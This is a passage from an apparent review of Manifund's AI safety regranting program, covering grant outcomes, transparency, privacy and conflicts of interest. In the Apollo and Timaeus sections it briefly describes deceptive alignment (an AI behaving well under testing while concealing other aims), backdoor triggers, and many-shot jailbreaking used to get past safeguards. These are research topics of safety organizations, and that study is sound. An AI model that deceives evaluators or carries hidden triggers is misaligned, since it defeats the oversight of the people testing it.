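It is also unclear how much the project needed Manifund. Putz pointed out that Leech could have applied directly to an existing Open Philanthropy program for work that helps people enter the field. Chen replied that Leech might reasonably not have considered it, because the program seemed meant for public outreach and the application looked long and slow for such a small request. He had also assumed that Open Philanthropy preferred grants above $100,000. Putz agreed that the review was atypical for the program, but said that his team made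 many grants below $100,000 and would probably have decided on this one in much less than three months. Manifund may therefore have helped more by making it easy to ask for funding than by providing the money.

Leech published *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* on December 29, 2024, roughly on time. It had new entries for each research program's broad approach and its "target case", or how hard the program assumes it will be to make AI safe. It also included commentary on the year, such as a warning that the latest reasoning models relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, than earlier ones had. In his final report, Leech wrote that only one entry had needed notable corrections, although he didn't take this as strong evidence that the rest were right. A search of conference papers had turned up some neglected academic work, but less than he had hoped.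 He had also aimed to have more than half of the people he covered approve their entries, but the report gives no figure for this.

Leech did not produce the polished report for policymakers. He said he had dropped it after comments from funders, and Richardson added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to pay for it. Leech spent the money on salaries and kept the surplus for the 2025 edition.

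Richardson reviewed the grant in 2025 and noted that the update had received about half as many upvotes as the original on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. This was somewhat worse than he had hoped, but he would still have supported the grant if he had known. He reported that Nanda was "less optimistic" than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good, but didn't give Nanda's reasons. Nanda may not have changed his mind much, since he had doubted from the start that the field had changed enough to need more than a basic update.

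## The first AI safety grants and what became of them

Leech's review was a single document, but many of the program's earliest grants went to people trying to start something longer-lasting. Three years is long enough to see how some of those attempts turned out.

In August 2026, Manifund published a list of its best regrants. Its staff had asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool, to rank every regrant in hindsight, and they listed the tool's top five choices and its eighth. One of the six entries covers the grants to both Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia, so the table below has seven rows.

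| Project | Regrantors | Amount | Date | Stage when funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | Hubinger, Weinberg, Abramovitch, Kidd | $143,200 | From August 2023 | A plan for six months of research |
| Apollo Research | Hume, Hubinger, Abramovitch | $335,000 | August to December 2023 | A new organization of eight people |
| Joseph Bloom | Abramovitch | $25,000 | July 2023 | Six months into independent research |
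| Neuronpedia | Chen | $2,500 | July 2023 | An online game |
| Rob Long | Becker | $7,200 | October 2023 | A philosopher about to look for a job |
| ChinaTalk | Becker, Hubinger | $37,000 or $38,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 | A part-time newsletter and podcast |
| WMDP benchmark | Hendrycks | $190,000 | January 2024 | A student research project |

### Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, posted a proposal through Manifund's open call in the summer of 2023. He and three colleagues wanted six months to find out whether a new approach, developmental interpretability, was worth pursuing.

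Some changes in a neural network happen suddenly during training. Researchers call these changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. In developmental interpretability, researchers look for these transitions and study what structure has formed inside the network at each one. If most of the important structures form this way, researchers might catch a dangerous ability as it emerges instead of searching for it in a finished model. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory's learning coefficient measures a network's effective complexity and may help to reveal a transition.

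The team had already run a summit on the theory for about 40 people in person and 140 online. One member, Daniel Murfet, was a mathematics professor with dozens of published papers. The team wrote in its Manifund proposal that it had no other funding yet but had applied to SFF and Lightspeed Grants.

Hubinger gave $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than he could have learned from the proposal. Weinberg considered setting up a dominance assurance contract, in which an organizer promises backers a bonus if a project misses its target. She instead offered to match other people's gifts at 10%, which was simpler, and Hubinger accepted. Abramovitch added $10,000 to help the project raise more than $125,000, and Kidd also contributed. Hoogland eventually withdrew $144,650, which included about $1,500 from small donors.

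In his posted reasons, Abramovitch relied heavily on his opinion of the people. He liked the low cost of the researchers, the chance to bring Murfet into AI safety and the possibility that the project would lead to a new organization. He thought that if singular learning theory proved sound, a great deal of knowledge from physics and chemistry would apply to neural networks, but he admitted that he was "not equipped to judge" the theory. His support therefore adds little to Hubinger's as evidence that the research was promising. He also disclosed that he might hire one of the team, Stan van Wingerden, as a consultant.

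The team launched Timaeus in October 2023, with Hubinger as one of its two advisers. In its announcement, Timaeus said the strongest objection it knew of was that, although phase transitions certainly occur in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

The work largely followed the plan. The team studied transitions in two kinds of network that other researchers had already examined closely: tiny models that store more features than they have neurons, and language models that learn to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Each study led to a paper. The team only partly finished a third task, applying the same analysis to a wider range of models. In his final report on Manifund, Hoogland called the project "a major success" and wrote that results in several settings had confirmed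 the main predictions. He added that helping people understand neural networks was not enough, and that the research now had to make direct progress on alignment.

Hoogland was reporting on his own work. Richardson agreed that the project had shown the approach was worth pursuing, but he did not claim to be a good judge of the research. Interest has at least spread beyond the original four people. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work in the area.

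At its launch, Timaeus said it could use another $500,000. SFF provided most of that within months, giving $455,000 according to Manifund (2026), though Richardson and Abramovitch give a rounder figure of $500,000. The team had already applied to SFF when it posted its Manifund proposal, so Timaeus might well have existed without Manifund, and Richardson thinks it probably would have found the money. The main benefit of the Manifund grant was an earlier start, by months according to Hoogland, who is also fairly sure that the regrantors' public support helped with SFF.

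Manifund's donors gave much less when Timaeus returned in 2024. In Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, the team proposed four projects, for which it wanted $670,000. It received $80,680, nearly all of it in donations of $50,000 and $30,000. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, more than a year after the work had stopped, and went through the four results on Manifund:

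- The team did not build its planned detector for backdoors, the hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Someone else independently succeeded with a closely related method.
- It did not carry out its study of many-shot jailbreaking, which uses long prompts full of examples to get past a model's safeguards.
- It never published its work on tests based on how a model functions internally, partly because other researchers had taken up the main ideas. Some of what remained went into a paper that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded.
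- Its work on whether training favors deceptive models led to a position paper and to research that continues.

By then, Timaeus had much larger backers. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Timaeus grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. The funder's own list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses, presumably the smaller grant.

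In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that launched under the name Sequent. Resolution aims to combine theory, experiments and automated research to find principled reasons for trusting that an advanced AI system will behave well outside the lab. Four of Resolution's seven listed founders came from Timaeus: Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three came from AISI, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution.

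Coefficient Giving then approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever, as it announced in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organization needs. Resolution had nearly 30 staff in August, according to a job notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

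This is a remarkable outcome for a six-month project, but Coefficient Giving described the $160 million grant as support for a new organization under Irving, and no one valued Timaeus itself at that amount. Resolution also plans to work on several kinds of theory that Timaeus never worked on. Manifund's claim that its 2023 stake has grown 53 times assumes that Timaeus deserves a fifth of the credit.

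### Apollo Research

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 and already had enough money to pay its team for about a year when it came to Manifund. In its proposal, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, it asked for about $600,000 to add three people, each costing $150,000 to $250,000 per year.

Apollo was mainly worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during tests while concealing different aims. A sufficiently capable system might fool every behavioral test, so evaluators would also need to examine its internal workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. Apollo therefore planned to work on interpretability as well as behavioral tests for deception and related abilities, such as long-term planning. It hoped to combine the two approaches in a single set of tests.

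The proposal said that Apollo could not publicly list its funders in detail. Chen asked for at least a total. After checking with its largest backers, Apollo disclosed about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 in SFF speculation grants. Other donors had given less than $200,000 in total.

Chen had heard almost nothing but praise for Apollo and expected Manifund to fund it, but he gave three reasons not to: other funders were likely to step in, Manifund might do more good as the first backer of small projects, and Apollo might not be able to find and manage so many good people at once. Apollo replied that its popularity had partly hurt it, because several funders had assumed that someone else would cover the funding gap.

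Hubinger and Hume agreed to give Apollo $300,000 together. Hume gave $200,000 because he preferred Apollo over his other options more strongly than Hubinger did. Hubinger wrote that if he were designing a new alignment organization, its agenda would be close to Apollo's, and disclosed that he had mentored one of the founders, Marius Hobbhahn. Hume pointed to the founders' earlier research, which had contributed to work at Anthropic. He also thought a London organization could hire talented people who would struggle to get American visas. Abramovitch added $9,999. He considered Apollo expensive per person and didn't understand why Open Philanthropy and SFF had not funded it fully.

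Further gifts brought the regrantors' total to $335,000 by December. At Apollo's estimate of $200,000 per person, that would employ fewer than two of the three new researchers for a year. It was about 14% of the money Apollo had raised by then, counting only disclosed amounts. The grant was therefore useful, but Manifund deserves only a small share of the credit for what followed.

Hubinger had worried that Apollo would grow too quickly and that a small organization would struggle to get access to the most advanced models. Apollo did get access, and Apollo Research (2024) reported that it was testing models for leading AI companies before release and advising the companies on their safety frameworks. About a year later, Apollo was looking for an engineer to run evaluations on major labs' models "every couple of weeks". Two of Apollo's three regrantors worked at Anthropic, which Manifund names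 as one of the companies whose models Apollo has tested.

Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further $2,178,700 in funding for Apollo. Manifund estimates that Apollo had around forty staff in 2026 and raised about $20 million that year for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo had told donors in 2023 that it planned to become one. Abramovitch had wanted it to remain a nonprofit.

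Interpretability became less prominent at Apollo Research. In an early recruitment post, Apollo sought people for both evaluations and interpretability, and said that looking inside models would make evaluations more reliable. But *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, an undated job advertisement that appears to be later, says Apollo is not hiring for interpretability. Apollo may therefore have succeeded by concentrating on evaluations, although Hubinger had hoped to fund both and was especially enthusiastic about combining them.

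It is also hard to trace particular results to the grant. Apollo sent Manifund a link to a review of its first year, which covered the projects that had used the money. Apollo closed the project page in late 2025, explaining that it had forgotten about the page for a long time. Manifund finds this grant less exciting than some of its other successes because Apollo had already received $2 million.

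### Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia and Rob Long

The effects of small grants to individuals are easier to trace, since the recipient can say what the money allowed them to do. Abramovitch spent half of his original budget on a $25,000 grant to Bloom, who had been doing independent research for six months. Bloom helped maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for interpretability research, and taught at ARENA, a training program.

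Abramovitch also relied on Nanda's opinion. Bloom was Nanda's top choice in the Nonlinear Network, through which AI safety projects could apply to many funders at once. Nanda also said that many people wanted to hire Bloom. Abramovitch's main reservation was that Bloom might do better in one of those jobs, where he would have a mentor.

Manifund says that Abramovitch's $25,000 enabled six months of research, but it omits another $25,000 from a private donor, Dylan Mavrides, which the project needed to reach its minimum. When Abramovitch made his grant, he wrote that $50,000 would ideally put Bloom at ease for six months. The two donors deserve equal credit, although Abramovitch acted first.

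Bloom had proposed to study models that learn from sequences of actions, but his most widely used work was SAE Lens, a software library for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can more easily interpret. He also worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a collection of such autoencoders for its Gemma models, and now leads work on model transparency at AISI. When someone questioned his research direction in 2023, Abramovitch replied that Bloom had "earned the right to go the direction he thinks is best".

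Abramovitch later reported on Manifund that Bloom was sending monthly updates, and rated the grant "10/10". Its success fit awkwardly with the general view he had given in his comments on Apollo, that funders should be wary of independent researchers, with rare exceptions, until organizations like Apollo had all the money they needed.

Chen's $2,500 for Neuronpedia, the project's first funding, went to Johnny Lin, a programmer who was making a game about AI safety. Lin gave up the game and turned Neuronpedia into an open-source platform for exploring the insides of AI models. Manifund says that DeepMind and Anthropic use it, and that Lin and Bloom later built tools together. Neuronpedia's later funders included the LTFF and SFF. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors were still supporting related work in August 2025, when Nanda gave about $7,000 to SAELens and other projects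 at Decode Research, an organization where Bloom had worked. The first $2,500 can't have paid for much of this development. At best, it encouraged Lin to keep going until larger funders took an interest.

Becker paid Rob Long, a philosopher, $7,200 for five weeks of work on AI consciousness and moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally), when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Long believed there was a worrying chance that AI systems would soon become conscious. He knew people at the leading AI companies and had experiments ready to run. He needed only a desk, access to models and a little help from engineers, but he was unsure whether to ask. Becker called the situation "preposterous".

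A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which works on the possible welfare of AI systems. Manifund reports that Eleos has raised more than $2 million from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. It also credits Eleos with the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In his final report, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch".

Long knows best what he would have done without the grant. He was already a leading expert with strong connections, and he might have founded Eleos anyway after a period in another job. But the grant was so small that it could have been worthwhile even if it made little difference. If it raised the chance of Eleos existing by just one percentage point, a donor who valued Eleos at the $2 million it has since raised would value that increase at $20,000, nearly three times what Becker spent.

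### ChinaTalk and the WMDP benchmark

Becker was also an early backer of ChinaTalk, which covers China, technology and US-China relations. In 2023, Jordan Schneider and Caithrin Rintoul ran it part-time on $35,000 a year. It had 26,000 subscribers and had never had an outside funder. Becker explained that philanthropists avoided the subject because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and that advertisers could be nervous for similar reasons. Schneider hoped to get by on subscriptions.

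Becker started with $10,000 and added four smaller payments over the following months. The transactions on his Manifund page come to $17,550, and Hubinger provided the rest of the grant. Richardson gives a total of $37,000, while Manifund's 2026 list gives $38,000. Either sum was enough to double ChinaTalk's budget for a year, so Schneider could spend less time on the consulting work that supported him.

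By the time Richardson reviewed the grant in 2025, ChinaTalk had 51,000 subscribers and a team of six. It had translated an interview with Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and covered the company's rise well before January 2025, when DeepSeek surprised most of the West. Manifund now has five full-time staff and lists Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving among its funders.

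ChinaTalk was already doing well in 2023, so it would probably have grown somewhat anyway. Its value to a donor also depends on why they gave. Schneider had wanted to hire a full-time fellow who, he believed, would be the only researcher in the English-speaking world working solely on China and AI safety. But ChinaTalk also covers subjects such as chip policy and elections in Taiwan. A donor who thinks, as Richardson does, that good US-China relations are essential to AI safety might count all of that coverage as a benefit, while one who wanted to pay for AI safety research would count much less of it.

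Hendrycks's $190,000 grant for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark was several times larger. It dates from January 2024 and was probably part of the year-end rush to spend D's money. A PhD student and an undergraduate used the money to pay consultants, who developed about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge, covering cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions stand in for more dangerous knowledge that researchers can't safely publish.

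The benchmark is useful for research on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. After successful unlearning, a model should do badly on the WMDP questions but about as well as before on harmless ones. Manifund calls WMDP the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge in this field. That is a good return on one grant to two students, though its adoption shows only that researchers needed a common test, not that unlearning makes released models safer.

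Hendrycks brought up the WMDP grant in 2025, just after Richardson had described his $250,000 grant to the Center for AI Safety's own platform as a poor fit for regranting. Richardson argued that a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks's work could give to the center directly. Hendrycks disagreed and suggested WMDP as a better example, since it had "similar characteristics" and more time to prove its worth. His reply is reasonable as a defense of the project's quality. But if the two grants were similar, Richardson's objection applies to both, because he was asking whether the grant needed a regranting program, regardless of its results.

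### Grants that fell short

The Timaeus, Apollo, Bloom, Neuronpedia and Long grants made up about $0.5 million of the $2.06 million that Manifund sent to projects in 2023. Other grants from the same months achieved much less, and at least one project had still not started months after receiving its money.

For that project, Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple wanted to combine brain-computer interfaces with activation steering, a way of changing a language model's behavior by altering its internal activity as it runs. Abramovitch gave $15,000 in July 2023, and Hubinger matched it. Dalrymple was well known in the field, and reviewers in the Nonlinear Network had praised Thiergart's ideas. Abramovitch interviewed her and found her clever and articulate. He also thought AI safety needed more people who could manage projects. But he wrote that he knew too little about alignment or neurotechnology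 to judge the plan, which he described as "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". The project was also expensive, and Thiergart would be doing it alongside another job.

Abramovitch expected a few more donors to fund at least a smaller version of the project, but they didn't. When he asked for an update in early 2024, Thiergart told him that the project still had less than the minimum it needed to be viable, so the team had not started and the $30,000 was still in her account. She expected to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to a cheaper project or return the money. Abramovitch's transactions on Manifund show no refund, though Thiergart may have returned the money to Manifund or used it for another project.

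Manifund's minimum funding rule should have prevented this, so the minimum on the page must have been lower than what the work required. Abramovitch praised Thiergart's honesty and said he was still "bullish" on her, and Manifund later made her a regrantor.

Lucy Farnik, a PhD student, also went ahead with far less than she wanted. She asked for between $500 and $38,000 toward her salary while she looked for hidden goals inside AI models. Her Manifund account shows a withdrawal of $1,590, about 4% of her maximum. Her $500 minimum let her keep that sum, but donors could not expect it to pay for the research she had described. She continued in interpretability at MATS, with Nanda as her mentor, and offered to share experiments with newcomers who wanted to collaborate. In her closing report, she wrote that all the money had gone toward her salary and that she had forgotten to close the project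 after her previous update.

Holly Elmore's main difficulty was legal. She wanted to organize a movement for a moratorium on the most advanced AI development, and Manifund named her proposal among its favorites in July 2023. But the work might involve political advocacy, and Manifund was unsure how much of it a charity could fund, so regrantors' ability to decide quickly was of limited use to her. She set up a GoFundMe page so that individuals could support her in the meantime, and Becker later gave her $2,500 through Manifund.

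Abramovitch and Hubinger also backed independent researchers who received less attention than Bloom. Abramovitch gave the researcher Kunvar $8,500 to study how features interact inside language models. The grant covered computing costs and a very low salary, and he hoped it would lead to a place at MATS or a similar program. He also paid the last $4,800 toward a project by Lawrence, another independent researcher, whom Hubinger had encouraged to apply. Hubinger thought highly of Lawrence's record but warned on Manifund that little might come of the grant beyond keeping him "learning and doing work". Neither project is on Manifund's 2026 list.

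## What publishing proposals and reasons gained and cost

Manifund publishes proposals, comments and payments, so anyone can look up why Abramovitch backed the brain-computer project that never started. In its 2023 application to Open Philanthropy, Manifund argued that this openness increases trust in funders, shows applicants what funders want and lets new grantmakers build a public record.

Visitors can also read proposals before anyone has decided whether to fund them, including proposals that never receive money. A regrantor's profile shows past donations and the money left to spend. Manifund's *Joel Becker*, for example, showed $99,164 left. Donors can have more privacy, as the donor called D did.

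### What Manifund and other funders publish

PIBBSS, the research organization that Kidd supported, is a useful comparison because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also backed it. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,014,000 for PIBBSS for "general support". SFF divided its twelve evaluators into three groups and published how much each group recommended, but not why. Three evaluators in one group accounted for $1,002,000, while the six in the largest group recommended only $12,000. SFF named nine of the twelve evaluators, and the other three chose to remain anonymous.

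Readers can see Kidd's reasons for donating to PIBBSS in his frank comment, but they can't tell how other regrantors who didn't comment rated it. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended further grants to other donors, beyond what Tallinn was paying for. Manifund's pages don't do this directly.

The LTFF, which closed in August 2026, used to publish its managers' reasons in regular reports. The reports came out late, and EA Funds said they took up time that managers needed for evaluating applications. EA Funds then set up a database that listed each grant's project summary, recipient and amount. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues still wrote up a selection of grants in more detail in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*.

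According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organization lists the vast majority of its grants in databases, usually within a few months. Until mid-2025, it also published a page for most grants with a brief summary of the recipient's work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, staff sometimes let recipients check the wording first.

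In 2025, Manifund claimed to "provide more detail per grant compared to every other AI safety grantmaker". It offered no comparison, but the claim is probably true of a typical grant, since other funders usually publish a line or a short summary and Manifund publishes the whole proposal. However, applicants write most of that detail. The regrantors' own explanations vary widely, and their length has little to do with the size of the grant.

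Adam Gleave gave $10,500 for introductory materials on singular learning theory. He wrote that interest in the theory had exploded and that "good introductory resources could save people a lot of time". He also described the recipient's master's thesis, teaching experience and database of papers. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, gave Apart $100,000, almost ten times as much. He explained the grant in a single sentence, praising hands-on experimentation as a form of outreach and writing that "Apart seems to have executed on it really well".

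Some contributions have no visible explanation. Manifund's dashboard lists 25 contributions by regrantors to the eight largest projects of the 2025 cycle and quotes a reason for 19 of them. The other six total about $65,000, or about 6% of the money that regrantors gave the eight projects, and include $30,000 from Lauren Mangla to a single project. These regrantors may have explained themselves elsewhere on the site. But a donor who wanted to know why Ngo preferred Apart to other training programs would learn less from his comment than from a good LTFF report.

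### How openness helped projects

The best evidence that openness helps comes from funders who found projects through Manifund. Matt Putz's discovery of the Shallow Review is the clearest case, because he described it himself and Open Philanthropy recorded the grant. In its review of 2023, Manifund reported that someone had contacted Kidd about funding MATS after seeing the MATS proposal, but didn't say whether they gave anything. The proposal for bacteria that might prevent tooth decay reached the top of Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, when the company behind it was just starting.

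Regrantors also found projects through the open call. Chen spent half of his first budget on people who had applied through it, including Holly Elmore and Neuronpedia's Johnny Lin. Without it, these applicants would have had to write to each regrantor separately.

It is harder to know how much regrantors' endorsements help. Hoogland told Richardson that endorsements had helped Timaeus with SFF, but SFF could also have learned of Hubinger's support from his role as an adviser. A public comment by a respected researcher might matter more for a less well-connected applicant.

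Applicants can also answer questions before anyone decides whether to fund them. Brian Wang, who wanted money to design antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, discussed his plan with Becker in the comments. He called the exchange "a breath of fresh air". Most funders hold such discussions in private, so later applicants can't learn from them.

### What Becker learned from regranting in public

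Becker described his first year as a regrantor in unusual detail. He recommended eight grants worth about $51,000 in total, including the ones to ChinaTalk, Rob Long and Elmore. He had expected his large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of the eight came from asking his contacts for recommendations. Only the grant to Long relied on private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway.

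He offered several explanations. He had spent an isolated year with few in-person conversations, and he suspected such conversations mattered more than a large network. His $50,000 budget was too small for the most ambitious suggestions, such as paying a talented person to start an organization. When asked for recommendations, people tended to think of existing projects rather than imagine new ones. Most of his grants went instead to projects that other funders had missed or avoided. Three recipients, including Long, asked for money only because Becker had prompted them.

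Working in public made Becker more careful. He felt responsible for whether projects went ahead, didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers, and for many projects had no prior approval from other funders to rely on. He thought these pressures affected him more than the larger sums did. The pressures also made him dissatisfied with his own charitable giving, and he planned to replace his recurring donations with less frequent, more carefully considered ones.

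Becker estimated that a process like his would take about 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85, not counting the extra hours he had put in because he enjoyed it. That is about 12 hours a month over the roughly five months he was active. Manifund later asked regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. A regrantor with eight grants can spare this time more easily than an LTFF manager with hundreds of applications, but the time required may still explain why busy people write so little about large grants.

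Becker also doubted that each regrantor could keep finding good projects at the same rate. He had known from the start that he wanted to fund Long. After that grant, he wrote, anyone backing Becker as a regrantor was betting on his taste rather than his private information. He would still have been happy to give away more than $400,000 in the same period. Chen thought that most regrantors with $50,000 could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year well, and that Manifund could always add more regrantors.

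Published amounts let Becker criticize the program as a whole. He pointed out that more than 30% of Manifund's money had gone to MATS, Apollo and the LTFF, none of which he thought had a special need for regranting. (Abramovitch blamed the LTFF's share on a matching offer, which he called misguided.)

The record also helped Becker. Manifund cites him as a newcomer who became a good regrantor and then joined METR, which measures what AI models can do. He now works at Anthropic, and Manifund wants him back because of his "prescient" earlier grants. Donors used the record much less. Becker noticed only one person adding money to regrantors' budgets, and most of it went to his. A list of grants also leaves out projects regrantors turned down. For example, Becker had liked Lawrence's research but left it to people who could judge it better.

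### Applicants and projects that need privacy

When Manifund launched the program, a commenter suggested that some details, such as a request for medical expenses, should be visible only to donors. Chen replied that in an ideal world almost nothing would be private, except dangerous information such as how to build a bomb. He credited this attitude with much of Manifold's success, but he also put the chance that the policy would change within a year at about 30%. Another commenter pointed out that publicity affects people with rare names more, because a request for money might stay attached to their name for years, while someone called John Smith is hard to find with a search engine.

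The LTFF's reports give some idea of how many people care about this. Bergal and colleagues recorded that the fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, and that 52 recipients, about one in six, had asked it not to publish a report on their grants. Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund paid out 141 grants over the next eleven months. Thirteen recipients wanted no public report and another 25 wanted an anonymous one. These 38 recipients received about $1.3 million, a quarter of the money.

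Some of them might have accepted publicity if they had had no choice. But they had already won a grant, whereas on Manifund they would have had to publish their request first, with no guarantee of funding. The LTFF's figures may therefore understate how many people a public application puts off. In 2023, Manifund directed such people to three funders, including the LTFF. The LTFF's closure leaves them with fewer options, although EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced a successor with much the same scope.

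Publicity can also damage the work. Coefficient Giving withholds a few grants because publishing them could endanger recipients or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. Some of Manifund's regrants seem close to meeting that standard. In October 2025, Kidd gave $10,000 to a project whose public title describes it as a "targeted persuasion campaign" for an AI treaty between the United States and China. Both the officials it hoped to persuade and its opponents could read about it. The applicants presumably decided that the money or the openness was worth the risk.

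Epoch AI left most of the details out of its proposal for a test of advanced AI models. Richardson, who reviewed the grant, worried that AI companies might use such a test to train more capable models, and he could not find out who would own the test. He accepted that Epoch had reasons for confidentiality. But although the grant was on Manifund's public site, other regrantors had little to discuss, and other funders found it hard to judge whether to contribute.

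An individual regrantor can sometimes fund a project publicly more easily than an institution can. Aidan O'Gara makes grants at Longview, a philanthropic organization that rarely considers anything below $200,000. Manifund gave him a budget in 2025 partly to let him support projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. A named individual can take more risks with his reputation than an organization with many donors can. This works only if readers distinguish O'Gara's opinion from Longview's, which they may not do.

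### Criticism and following the first donor

The argument about Rachel Weinberg's budget showed how unpleasant public criticism can be. The critic posted anonymously and left out Weinberg's name to make the discussion slightly harder to find. Another commenter still thought that most people in her position would find it very hurtful. Chen replied, fairly, by inviting readers to judge Weinberg by her grants and her code. But few researchers would want to start a similar discussion about a colleague who might later review their own proposal.

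Manifund's staff have felt the same pressure. In 2025, when Richardson described three regrants as poor fits for the program, Chen added that Manifund was grateful to the regrantors and wasn't calling the grants bad, and that he admired some of the recipients. Richardson's objections were mild and specific, and he published both Gleave's defense of the grant to SaferAI and Dan Hendrycks's complaint about being on the list. Volunteers might quit if Manifund were any harsher.

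Most doubts about proposals probably never get posted on the site. Regrantors explain their grants on a form, but nobody has to explain why they passed over a proposal. An applicant with no pledges may be unable to tell whether regrantors disliked the idea or never read it. Becker tried to do better by posting critical questions and asking others to criticize his own decisions.

The Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictionalized grants, based on ones it had narrowly accepted or rejected. Donors could see roughly where the fund's standard lay, and no applicant was publicly rejected. This was a safer way to explain refusals, but it did not help real applicants who wanted to know what was wrong with their plans.

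Public enthusiasm also causes problems, because later donors can see who gave first and follow them. In 2025, Richardson cited the four regrantors behind Timaeus as a sign that several experts thought it worth funding. A year later, Manifund wrote that Weinberg and Kidd had added money to Timaeus on the strength of Hubinger's funding and endorsement, and presented this as a benefit of regranting in a group. If some of the four were following Hubinger, their support was much weaker evidence than four separate judgments would have been, and a later funder who was impressed by the number of names would have counted Hubinger's opinion more than once.

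Similarly, on four of Becker's grants, other regrantors wrote that they agreed with his reasoning or deferred to it. He reasonably took this as a sign that they respected his judgment, but it didn't show that they had checked his reasoning. When he gave $150,000 to Lyptus, a small research group in Sydney, he was just as open about relying on others, writing that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues".

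Small donations are especially easy to misread. Becker sometimes gave a little money to show interest, without meaning to endorse the whole project, so that regrantors wouldn't all wait for someone else to donate first. Abramovitch would have preferred budgets large enough to fully fund projects, instead of gifts of $1,000 or $2,000 meant to attract more funding.

### Conflicts of interest

Regranting relies on people who know the applicants, so conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, which is why he could judge him. Gleave had mentored the recipient of his $10,500 grant and still worked with him. In May 2026, Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which, judging by its title, came from the group he mentors at MATS. In each case the regrantor probably knew more about the applicant's ability than any committee would, but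 he also had reasons to want the applicant to succeed that an outside donor would not share.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and an event venue, received $135,000 from four regrantors in the 2025 cycle. Thomas Larsen, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added a conflict-of-interest note to his $10,000 donation. Mangla gave $50,000 and disclosed that she worked at the same group, which had been collaborating with Lightcone. Both also gave reasons that don't depend on those ties, saying they thought highly of Lightcone's work and believed it had trouble getting money from the usual funders.

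Readers of these notes know to be cautious but can't tell how much the ties mattered. Larsen and Mangla may have valued Lightcone more because they had seen its work up close, or because its success would help their own projects. They probably couldn't fully separate these motives themselves. The wider network is also hard to see from individual notes. A month before Larsen's donation, Chen, Nanda and Kidd each gave $5,000 to the AI Futures Project's own research. There is no sign that anyone was returning a favor, but regrantors who also raise money from each other have good reason to be polite about each other's work.

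Other funders kept people with conflicts of interest further from the decision. In an earlier SFF round, the evaluators declared their conflicts and voted on them. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the organization but could not otherwise join the discussion or recommend money for it. Any other evaluator who liked the project could still support it, which limited the harm to applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to the communities it funds, and it covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones.

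Becker once followed a stricter conflict-of-interest rule than Manifund required. He knew of a promising biosecurity project in Britain but had a conflict with the recipient, so he recommended it to Gavriel Kleinwaks instead of funding it himself. Kleinwaks interviewed the team, decided that a short piece of work might win government support for the technology, and granted $41,700. The project got a second opinion and still received the money in time for an October deadline.

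Manifund could ask for a similar handover whenever a regrantor has a close tie to an applicant. The extra delay seems acceptable for large grants, but for small ones a handover would remove much of the advantage of letting one person decide, and some projects might lose the only regrantor who understood them. A second regrantor from the same circle also might not be very independent.

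## Individual donors who fund alongside regrantors

Regrantors often know one another and the people they fund, but anyone can donate to the same projects. Outside donors have given little of the money for the projects that regrantors backed most heavily, though a few large gifts have mattered a great deal to other projects on the site.

### What a donor can do with an account

Donors first pay into a Manifund account, which has a cash balance and a charity balance. They can withdraw cash or move it to the charity balance. Money in the charity balance is already a gift to Manifund, so they can't take it back, but donors in the United States can deduct it from their taxable income.

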